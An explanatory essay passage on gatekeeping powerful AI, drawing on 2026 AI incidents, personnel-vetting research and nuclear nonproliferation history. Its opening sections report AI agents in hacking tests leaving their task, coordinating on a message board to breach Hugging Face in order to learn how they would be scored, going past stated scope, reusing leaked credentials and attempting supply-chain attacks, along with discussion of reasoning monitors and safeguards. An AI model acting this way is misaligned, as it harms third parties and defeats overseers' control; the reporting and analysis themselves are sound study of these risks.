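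Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the company had to use an open-weight Chinese model to analyse the attack because the safeguards on leading American models hindered the work. OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack on 20 July and announced this the next day. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

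METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their work would be scored. The agents had found a way to produce the answers within hours. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, they expected an automated scorer to fail any agent that reached its answer by the wrong route. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Many of the agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent posted "GO" and set a deadline. Some agents refused to take part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. That rate applies to agents that were already collaborating, not to the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 95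 per cent of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

OpenAI's staff had made mistakes too. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not given these tests all the safeguards its public products have. An internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those observations were. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In later tests, giving a model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

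Those estimates are OpenAI's own, because METR's investigation did not cover safeguards. METR's three-person team had far too much material to read in six days, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR could not rule out that the model had misled the team.

### Simulations connected to the real world

A different mistake led to the four incidents covered in a review by Anthropic, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but they had misconfigured the system and it was connected to the open internet. To look for further cases, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million records of model activity, and found none as serious. Like METR's investigation, this search relied on a model to check model behavior.

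OpenAI (2026) describes a similar accident at Irregular, a company that tests its models. Irregular had invented a target for a hacking exercise and given it a name that happened to belong to a real website. A configuration error had also given the model internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The model broke into the real site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. A human expert given the same false information might have made the same mistake. The people who set up the test could have prevented the accident by checking the name and the connection.

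The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident, in July 2026. It was testing seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safety filters. The agents' instructions covered which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. According to OpenAI, AISI found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another company's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. AISI stopped the tests three days after they started, within about an hour of detecting the activity.

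Few users could be more trustworthy than a government institute that exists to make AI safer. Clearer instructions might have helped, but the agents also took actions that the task did not require.

### How often do models leave their task?

Accidents show that models can act outside their instructions, but not how often they do. AISI has measured this in two kinds of test. In July it reported that every model it had tested for hacking ability cheated at least some of the time. Axios reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of tests. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model took a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal, so the figure includes both minor and serious violations.

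The second test covered one serious kind of violation, supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks without permission in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

OpenAI, by contrast, says its own tests found Astra better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. The evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding tool. Both findings could be true. Astra may follow its instructions more reliably in everyday programming and still break them more often in a hacking exercise, where it can carry out attacks that a weaker model would fail to complete. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in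 Testing* that Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

AISI's findings don show how often Astra will go wrong for ordinary customers, because both tests were about hacking, and testers often run such tests with fewer safeguards than customers get. The findings may be more relevant to the vetted users of a tiered access programme, who also get fewer safeguards. Filters meant to stop malicious users can also restrain the model itself. METR thought OpenAI's hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions against Hugging Face if the company had left them on. A provider that relaxes safeguards for trusted users may therefore lose some protection against the model's own behaviour, and needs other controls to replace it.

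### When good people want different things

The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that every actor is trying to estimate the same thing, the action's true value for the common good. But sincere people may disagree about what the common good is. In the late 1970s, staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. They accepted that this might help more countries build the bomb, but thought it mattered more to break the secrecy that let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues use the episode as an example of unilateral action, and consider it perhaps too early to say whether the magazine was wrong.

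Evidence could in principle settle the factual parts of that dispute, such as how much the article would help a foreign weapons programme. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who helped start Britain's atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb, later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. But two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about how much public scrutiny is worth if it raises the risk of nuclear war.

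The same could happen with AI. Suppose a provider gives two honest security researchers a model that finds flaws in software. One publishes each flaw as soon as it's found, believing people have a right to know immediately when the software they depend on is unsafe. The other thinks this exposes people who can't protect themselves, and waits until the maker has fixed the flaw. In a war, loyal citizens on both sides could use the same model to attack each other's power stations, each believing they were defending their families. A background check would probably find nothing wrong with any of these people.

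When well-meaning people disagree, a vote can settle what they do but not who is right. A gatekeeper could avoid some of these conflicts by admitting only people who share its values, but it would then be selecting people for agreeing with it rather than for good character.

### What good character can prevent

Screening users for character reduces misuse and also helps somewhat against the other risks. A conscientious user is more likely to stop when something looks wrong, warn the people affected and publish what happened. OpenAI notified Hugging Face once it had traced the attack, and let outside investigators examine its records.

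The risk of honest misjudgement depends more on how many people can act alone and how they make decisions together. A small programme also reduces this risk, because fewer people could make the fatal choice. Accidents like those at Irregular and Anthropic's testing partner depend on competence, so examining an applicant's skills and equipment would do more to prevent them than judging the applicant's motives.

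How likely a model is to act outside its task depends on how its developer trained it, the task itself and the controls around it. The person giving the instructions can reduce the risk somewhat by setting a clear boundary and a solvable task, which leave the model less reason to cheat. But ExploitGym's agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face anyway.

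## Can trustworthy people be identified in advance?

To keep out people who would misuse a technology, a gatekeeper has to predict how applicants will behave. Governments have long tried to do this for employees with access to secrets, nuclear weapons and dangerous germs. It is difficult in large part because traitors and terrorists are so rare that even a fairly accurate test will flag mostly innocent people. Adjusting the test to avoid flagging innocent people will make it miss most of the guilty.

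### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

A polygraph, or lie detector, records physical signs such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical screening of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person nine times out of ten. This assumption was generous, because the council found a median of 0.86 in laboratory studies and expected real screening to be less accurate.

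The examiner must also decide how strong a reaction counts as failing. A sensitive threshold catches most spies, while a cautious one accuses few loyal employees. The committee calculated the results for both, and the last row follows from its figures:

| | Sensitive threshold | Cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
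| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, explains the last row. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is

P(spy | fail) = P(fail | spy) × P(spy) / P(fail).

At the sensitive threshold, 80 per cent of spies and 16 per cent of loyal employees fail, and one employee in a thousand is a spy. The probability that an employee who fails is a spy is therefore (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999), or about 0.005. A spy is five times as likely to fail as a loyal employee, so failing raises the odds of being a spy only from 1:999 to 5:999. Among 10,000 employees, the test would catch eight of the ten spies. For spies to make up half of those who fail, it could wrongly fail only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees.

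The cautious threshold classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but this is less accurate than passing everybody without a test, which would be correct 99.9 per cent of the time.

The same test would be much more useful against common misconduct. If one employee in ten were stealing, 36 per cent of those who failed at the sensitive threshold would be thieves, compared with under 3 per cent of those who passed. An employer worried about theft might reasonably use it, although many honest people would still fail.

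Combining tests should help. If a second test were equally accurate and made its errors independently, about 256 loyal employees and six spies would fail both. The committee saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods but found no serious studies of doing so. The errors also might not be independent, because a spy who has learned to control his breathing could fool both tests, and an anxious but loyal employee could fail both. The committee also cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react much as liars do, so they might be falsely accused more often than others.

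The committee concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees, and that a failed test should at most lead to further investigation. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, later reduced its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

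### Does character predict conduct?

Even a perfect lie detector would reveal only what applicants have done and what they now intend. A gatekeeper also needs to know what they will do later, perhaps under pressures they have never faced. Psychologists have long disputed whether people have stable traits that would allow such a prediction.

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. A child who cheated in one situation was only slightly more likely than others to cheat in another. The average correlation between the tests was about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed this study and many later ones in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that correlations between personality measures and behaviour in a particular situation seldom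 exceeded 0.3.

In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris drew the stronger conclusion that few people have broad traits such as honesty or compassion. Most have at best narrow ones, such as honesty in examinations. He cites a 1973 experiment in which John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students across a campus to give a talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway. Among students who had time to spare, 63 per cent offered some help, compared with 10 per cent of those told they were late.

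Mischel's critics had two good replies. Seymour Epstein showed that behaviour becomes much more predictable when researchers average it over many occasions. If any two single acts correlate at 0.23, for example, the standard formula for combining measurements implies that the averages of two sets of nine acts will correlate at about 0.73. David Funder and Daniel Ozer calculated that, in the famous experiments that were supposed to prove the power of situations, the situations' effects on behaviour were equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.4. So if traits predict behaviour weakly, situations do not predict it much better.

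Julia Annas, Rachana Kamtekar and other defenders of the idea of virtue object that Doris misunderstands it. They argue that the classical view treats virtue as a rare achievement that depends on good judgement, so experiments on ordinary people cannot refute that view. They may be right, but a gatekeeper would then have few virtuous applicants and still no way to recognise them.

Epstein's more useful reply is that traits predict someone's average behaviour over many occasions better than they predict a single act. A supervisor who has watched someone for years has seen hundreds of occasions, and can probably predict fairly well how that person will usually behave. But a catastrophic misuse is a single act, often in an unusual situation, and traits predict that kind of behaviour worst.

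### Tests of honesty at work

Employers have given *integrity tests* to millions of job applicants. Some tests include direct questions about theft and attitudes to it, while others measure traits such as conscientiousness. Researchers have a large body of data from these tests but disagree about how to interpret it.

Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt (1993) combined 665 correlations in a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary of many studies. They estimated a correlation of 0.41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, and found that the tests also predicted theft, absence and other bad behaviour. Much of the data came from companies that sold the tests.

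Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with stricter rules about which studies to include. They estimated correlations of only 0.15 with job performance and 0.32 with harmful behaviour at work. The correlation with harmful behaviour was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. Test publishers' own studies found a correlation of 0.27 with job performance, while other studies found 0.12. Ones and colleagues replied that the new analysis had left out relevant studies and corrected too little for imperfect measurements.

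Self-reports and records both have faults. People who admit to bad attitudes on a test may also be readier to admit to bad behaviour, which would inflate the correlation. Employers' records miss undiscovered thefts, which would reduce the correlation. The true correlation may lie between the two estimates, and either way the tests could reduce losses for an employer who hires thousands of people. But no one has checked the tests against mass murder or sabotage with AI, because there are too few cases to study.

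The same shortage affects forecasts of violence. After an army officer was accused of killing 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, the Pentagon asked its Defense Science Board whether anyone could have predicted the attack. *Violent Behavior Cannot Be Reliably Predicted, Panel Says* (Aftergood, 2012) reports the board's conclusion that nobody could yet reliably predict such attacks. The board advised the Pentagon to concentrate on preventing attacks and limiting their damage, and recommended teams to follow up when colleagues noticed worrying behaviour.

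### Does power change people?

An applicant's record shows how they behaved before they had the capability they are asking for. If power corrupts people, even an accurate judgement of their character could soon be out of date.

The best-known evidence that people given power will abuse it is poor. In 1971 Philip Zimbardo assigned students to act as guards or prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University, and he stopped the experiment after six days because the guards were mistreating the prisoners. Thibault Le Texier (2019) found in the archives that the organisers had told the guards how to behave and what results they hoped for. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what people do when an authority encourages mistreatment.

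Other researchers failed to reproduce another well-known result. Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap (2010) reported that standing or sitting in expansive "power poses" changed people's hormone levels and made them more willing to gamble. Their experiment had 42 participants. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tried again with 200. The participants said they felt more powerful, but neither their hormones nor their gambling changed. Carney later said she no longer believed the effect was real.

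Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) put participants in charge of groups and let them decide how to divide small sums of money. Leaders with more followers, or more freedom to choose, more often enriched themselves at the group's expense. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of having power. A laboratory game is very different from a bioweapon or a hacking tool, so this is weak evidence that power corrupts, but it is a reason to check people again after they get access.

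### Watching the people who handle nuclear weapons

The American armed forces repeatedly check people who work with nuclear weapons, the systems that control them or the materials inside them. Under the Personnel Reliability Program, the military must certify these people before they start, and they must keep meeting standards of mental stability, alertness, competence and reliability, according to ClearanceJobs (2025), a news site for people with security clearances.

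After the initial screening, supervisors and fellow workers must keep watching for signs of trouble. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in 1992 that the programme encouraged people to take themselves off nuclear duty if stress, illness or emotional trouble might affect their judgement. An official had to approve their return, with a doctor's advice if necessary. Removal was not a punishment, which probably made people more willing to report problems, though anyone who valued the job still had a reason to hide them.

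Over several years, the military permanently removed less than 4 per cent of the programme's members annually, for reasons including substance abuse and negligence. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985) gives an earlier figure of about 5,000 people a year, which the physician Herbert Abrams had taken from Defense Department records. Abrams inferred that thousands of people with similar problems must be on duty at any time. The department said it was satisfied with the programme. The figures are consistent with both views because they cover only the problems that supervisors found, and nobody knows how many they missed. They do show that initial screening was not enough, since everyone removed had passed it.

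The military supplements this judgement with a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or launch one by themselves. If one officer in a thousand were willing to attempt an unauthorised launch, and officers were paired at random, both members would be willing in only one pair in a million. The rule gives this protection even if nobody knows which officer is dangerous. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2019) treats both the rule and the reliability programme as administrative measures, to be judged together with guards, gates and the safety features built into the weapons.

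The calculation assumes that each officer's conduct is independent of the other's. In 2014 the Air Force found that about 90 missile-launch officers at a base in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. This shows that people the military had certified as reliable could break rules together and keep quiet about it, though cheating on a test is far less serious than starting a nuclear war. GAO later reported that the services revised their reliability standards after two official reviews of the nuclear forces in 2014.

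Rowan (2015) reports in *A Perfect Record* that there had been no unauthorised launch or accidental nuclear explosion by 2015, despite several close calls. It is impossible to tell how much of this record is due to vetting and how much to locks, guards, the two-person rule or luck.

### Checking scientists who handle dangerous germs

The American system for biology relies more on records. Congress created it in 2002, after someone killed five people by mailing anthrax spores. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), the main rule is that no laboratory may give anyone access to certain dangerous germs and toxins without government approval, which depends on an FBI security risk assessment.

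This assessment is an electronic records check in which FBI staff look for legal grounds for refusal, such as a serious criminal conviction. Approval lasts three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the system. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven of them were in the country unlawfully, six had been convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had been the subject of a ruling on their mental condition by a court or similar authority. Four appealed, and all lost. There were between 10 and 30 refusals each year from 2015 to 2023.

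None of these refusals required an official to judge anyone's character. The low number alone doesn't show whether nearly all applicants are harmless, people who expect a refusal don't apply, or the check misses most dangerous people. The programme also says that work in its laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no known illness among the public since 2003, but that record depends on inspections and safe equipment as well as on who is allowed in.

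Laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, including the one that causes anthrax, must also assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards. The case of one scientist was a major reason for this requirement.

### Bruce Ivins

The anthrax letters reached news organisations and two US senators in September and October 2001. They killed five people and made 17 others ill. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which investigators found in only 15 American and three foreign laboratories. The sender had therefore probably worked in one of these laboratories or got the anthrax from someone who did.

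The investigators first gave much of their attention to the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He knew how an attack by post might work and had taken an antibiotic used against anthrax, and several people had told the FBI they suspected him. The investigation of him became public in August 2002. Years later the FBI excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the batch of spores it had come to regard as the source. The bureau examined more than 1,000 possible suspects in all, so it is not surprising that an innocent man fitted the profile.

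The batch belonged to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at Fort Detrick since 1980. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that he sent the letters alone. It cites his unexplained late hours in the laboratory before each mailing and a misleading sample of his spores that he gave investigators. Ivins died after an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested this evidence.

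Part of the case against Ivins is weaker than the Justice Department claimed. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's batch, but some of the matching mutations might have arisen separately in another one. The review did not cover the rest of the case or assess his guilt.

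Ivins had also passed a polygraph test in 2002. After investigators began to suspect him, two other examiners reviewed the results and saw "classic" signs that he had used tricks to pass. If they were right, the test missed the culprit. But they already knew that he was a suspect and had been taking psychiatric drugs, so hindsight may have influenced their reading.

A panel of experts, mostly psychiatrists, later studied Ivins' medical records under a court order. CBS News' *Panel* reports that they found he had a long history of mental illness when the Army hired him, and had revealed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist about a year earlier. He left this history off medical forms but gave the psychiatrist's name to background investigators, who never contacted her. The panel believed that the full history would have disqualified him from a security clearance and kept him away from anthrax.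 The Army granted him a clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and according to CBS News it did not require periodic reinvestigation until 2009.

If Ivins was guilty, better vetting might have stopped him, and it would have taken only a telephone call. This is the strongest evidence in the case that vetting can work. But the significance of the psychiatrist's notes is easier to see in hindsight. Many people have had psychiatric treatment, and very few of them will ever hurt anyone. A rule that excluded them all would turn away many good scientists and discourage others from seeking help. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no member of the panel believed there was a bioterrorist profile.

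Ivins's colleagues had years to notice that something was wrong. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) suggests that his superiors may not have known he had sought help, and that relatives and co-workers may have been reluctant to report him. Continuous evaluation works only if people are willing to report someone they like over signs that will usually turn out to be harmless.

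### What vetting can do without reading character

Vetting can deter people with something to hide from applying, and an employee who expects another check in three years has a reason to behave. The polygraph committee thought that lie detectors probably deterred some misconduct and led some people to confess, because people believed the tests worked. The committee also warned that the same belief can make managers careless about other protections.

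A records check can also easily exclude people who pose obvious risks. An accurate check of someone's records is enough to deny them access to a germ laboratory if they are under indictment, without a theory of personality, and a mistaken refusal usually does no more than disappoint one applicant.

The greatest benefit may come from combining vetting with supervision. American nuclear power stations test their workers for drugs and alcohol, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Summary of FFD Program Performance Reports for 1999* gives the results:

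| Reason for the test | Tests | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before giving access | 69,139 | 934 | 1.35% |
| Random | 54,457 | 140 | 0.26% |
| For cause, such as a supervisor's suspicion | 736 | 120 | 16.3% |

The for-cause tests were about 60 times as likely to be positive as the random ones. Supervisors chose whom to test for cause, which raised the base rate and made each test far more informative. Random tests found slightly more cases in total, but there were 74 times as many of them. Random testing may also have deterred drug use, which would help explain why so few of those tests were positive. The comparison has limits, because a supervisor can smell alcohol on someone's breath but can't detect a plan to commit sabotage so directly.

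### From thousands of users to millions

Suppose that ten million people apply to use a powerful AI model and that one in a million would cause a catastrophe with it, as in Bostrom's illustration. If the gatekeeper had a test as good as the committee's imaginary polygraph, the sensitive threshold would stop eight of the ten dangerous applicants. It would also reject about 1.6 million harmless ones, or 200,000 for each dangerous person it caught. At one working day per case, about 7,000 investigators would need a year to review them all. The cautious threshold would reject only about 39,000 harmless people, but it would let in eight of the ten dangerous applicants.

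Records checks would be much easier to expand. The FBI already runs more than 20 million a year on people who want to buy or carry guns. A similar system could bar AI users with serious convictions, though it would also exclude some who have reformed. It would let in almost everyone else, including anyone like Ivins, who had no disqualifying criminal record.

Personal supervision is the hardest part to expand. A missile officer works beside people who know how he normally behaves, and the roughly 9,000 scientists with access to dangerous germs work in 230 registered organisations that the government can inspect. An AI company doesn't know most of its customers and can observe only what they do with the model. It could ask their employers to supervise them, which is practical for a few thousand specialists in hospitals, laboratories and security firms, but someone using the model at home has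 no supervisor.

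## Why have so few countries built nuclear weapons?

Screening missile officers and weapons scientists makes a country's own bombs safer, but it doesn't stop other countries from building them. Governments have tried to prevent that since 1945, first by keeping the knowledge secret and later by controlling the materials. The secrets soon got out. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many officials feared in the 1960s.

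### A plan to share control

In January 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and few of its scientists expected that to last. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to propose a policy. Five consultants, led by the public official David Lilienthal, did most of the work. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), they proposed that nations hand over the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry to an international Atomic Development Authority. One of the consultants, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first bombs. According to Y-12, the Tennessee plant that enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, he suggested starting with the uranium mines and giving countries only small amounts of ore for peaceful use.

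The consultants did not trust a ban that relied on inspectors alone, because inspectors would have to work out what each government intended to do with its own mines and enrichment plants. If only the authority could run such facilities, any others would be violations, whatever their owners claimed. The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no great lead and would alert everyone else.

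The plan, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, required the United States to give up its advantage. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants counted knowledge as part of the American monopoly, and recognised that sharing it could speed up a rival's work on a bomb. They also warned that countries would need considerable time to adopt the plan and still more to put it into operation.

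President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added that violators must be punished and that no country could veto the punishment. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. Soviet diplomats wanted the weapons banned first and controls introduced later. They also relied on their veto in an organisation where the Americans could usually win a vote. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission backed the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement it went no further.

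*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tension, concern about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Both accounts are plausible, but within weeks of Hiroshima Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so a fairer plan might have failed too.

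### Secrets that had already leaked

While the diplomats argued, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which restricted almost all information about making nuclear weapons and their materials. Lawyers call such information "born classified" because it is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out on their own. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that the act also cut Britain off from this information, although British scientists had helped to build the first bombs.

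By then much of the most valuable information was in Moscow. Soviet intelligence had learned of Western research on the bomb by September 1941. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans tested the following month. British officials had cleared Fuchs for secret work although they had reports that he was a communist, and he did not confess until 1950.

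The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American design on 29 August 1949. Only weeks earlier, the CIA had estimated that the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could still have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without information from spies. If he is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly by only two or three years.

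The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz discusses, argues from this leak that an AI developer could not wait until it had almost built a powerful system and then use its lead to make that system safe. He argues that key ideas would leak even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, and that rivals would be close behind. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy does harm even when it works, because it prevents officials from hearing informed criticism and makes rivals less willing to trust one another.

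### Three physicists and a library

A country without spies might still work out a bomb design on its own. After France tested a bomb in 1960, American analysts worried about which country would be next, which they called the "Nth country problem". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory wanted to know whether a few capable physicists who had never worked on nuclear weapons could design a credible one from unclassified sources.

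The laboratory tested this at its Livermore site in California, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified government records. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two recent physics PhDs. Robert Selden, another new graduate, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use published books and papers, unclassified reports in the laboratory's library, and the laboratory's computers. Their goal was a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations" even if the nation had only a few.

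A staff committee oversaw the work, but the physicists could communicate with it only in writing, so that no one's facial expression would give them a hint. They needed security clearances to read their own work, because whatever they wrote about weapon design became secret at once.

The laboratory had expected the experiment to last a year, but it took nearly three, with about three person-years of work. Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966, then toured government agencies to present their results. They did not learn whether their weapon would have worked until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, an experienced weapons designer there, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". It would have been comparable in power to the Hiroshima bomb.

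This is strong evidence that secrecy can't stop competent physicists from designing a nuclear weapon. The three physicists knew that a bomb was possible, an advantage the scientists at Los Alamos didn't have. But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since the laboratory hired selectively and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had excellent computers for the time.

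More importantly, they never had to build anything. Their imaginary country would have had to spend about $60 million in 1960s money on a plant and roughly $10 million a year to run it, including salaries for several hundred people. The main expense was the plutonium. The experiment therefore showed that a small team could design a weapon, but that producing the plutonium for it still required an industry.

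### The government sues a magazine

The *Progressive*'s article about the hydrogen bomb tested whether a government could stop citizens from publishing what they had worked out themselves. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote the article from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories. When the government learned of it in early 1979, it asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication. Judge Robert Warren did so in March, reasoning that wrongly restricting the magazine's freedom for a time was a lesser error than wrongly allowing an article that might help bring about nuclear annihilation.

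The magazine appealed. Meanwhile, a researcher helping its defence found similar information in a report on the open shelves of the public library at Los Alamos, where officials had left it by mistake. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter with much of the same information, written by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped its case the next day, and the *Progressive* ran the article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government can classify ideas that private citizens develop on their own.

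The injunction lasted about six months. By suing, the government also confirmed that Morland had got something right, which may have made his article more useful to foreign weapons designers. Still, no country is publicly known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. Dobson and Selden's work suggests why an article would not be enough. They thought their own simpler weapon was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. A country needs fissile material and a working atomic bomb before it can test a hydrogen bomb.

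### Controlling the material

Governments have had more success controlling the fissile material a bomb needs, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a country can make only in large, specialised plants. The National Security Archive still describes access to these materials as the most significant barrier to the spread of the bomb. Several other measures depend on that barrier.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that governments do not divert material from civilian reactors and plants to weapons. They audit records, measure stocks, seal containers and install cameras. For decades they mostly visited sites that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while submitting to regular inspections. The IAEA then drew up stronger rules that let inspectors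 search more widely in countries that accept them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Many members complain that the five have not kept that promise. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop anyone else from getting nuclear weapons, a common interest that did not exist in 1946.

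Export controls were partly a response to India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on which equipment they would sell only under certain conditions.

Security guarantees reduce a country's reasons for wanting a bomb. American allies such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons to deter an attack. The guarantees also gave Washington leverage. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea, which depended on American troops, to abandon a secret weapons programme. But Britain and France built bombs although they belonged to NATO. Weaker promises have failed. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, partly in exchange for assurances that Russia would respect its borders, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again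 in 2022.

In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. By the end of that decade there were between six and eight, depending on whether India and South Africa are counted. China tested its first bomb in 1964, Israel probably had one by the late 1960s, Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. The nine countries that now have nuclear weapons are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

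The gap between Kennedy's forecast and the outcome doesn't prove that the controls worked. He was describing a danger he hoped to prevent, and some of the countries he had in mind may never have wanted a bomb. But political scientists count around 30 countries that explored building one at some time, so lack of interest can't be the whole explanation. It is hard to say how much each measure contributed, because governments introduced them together and there was only one Cold War to study.

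### Skill that nobody wrote down

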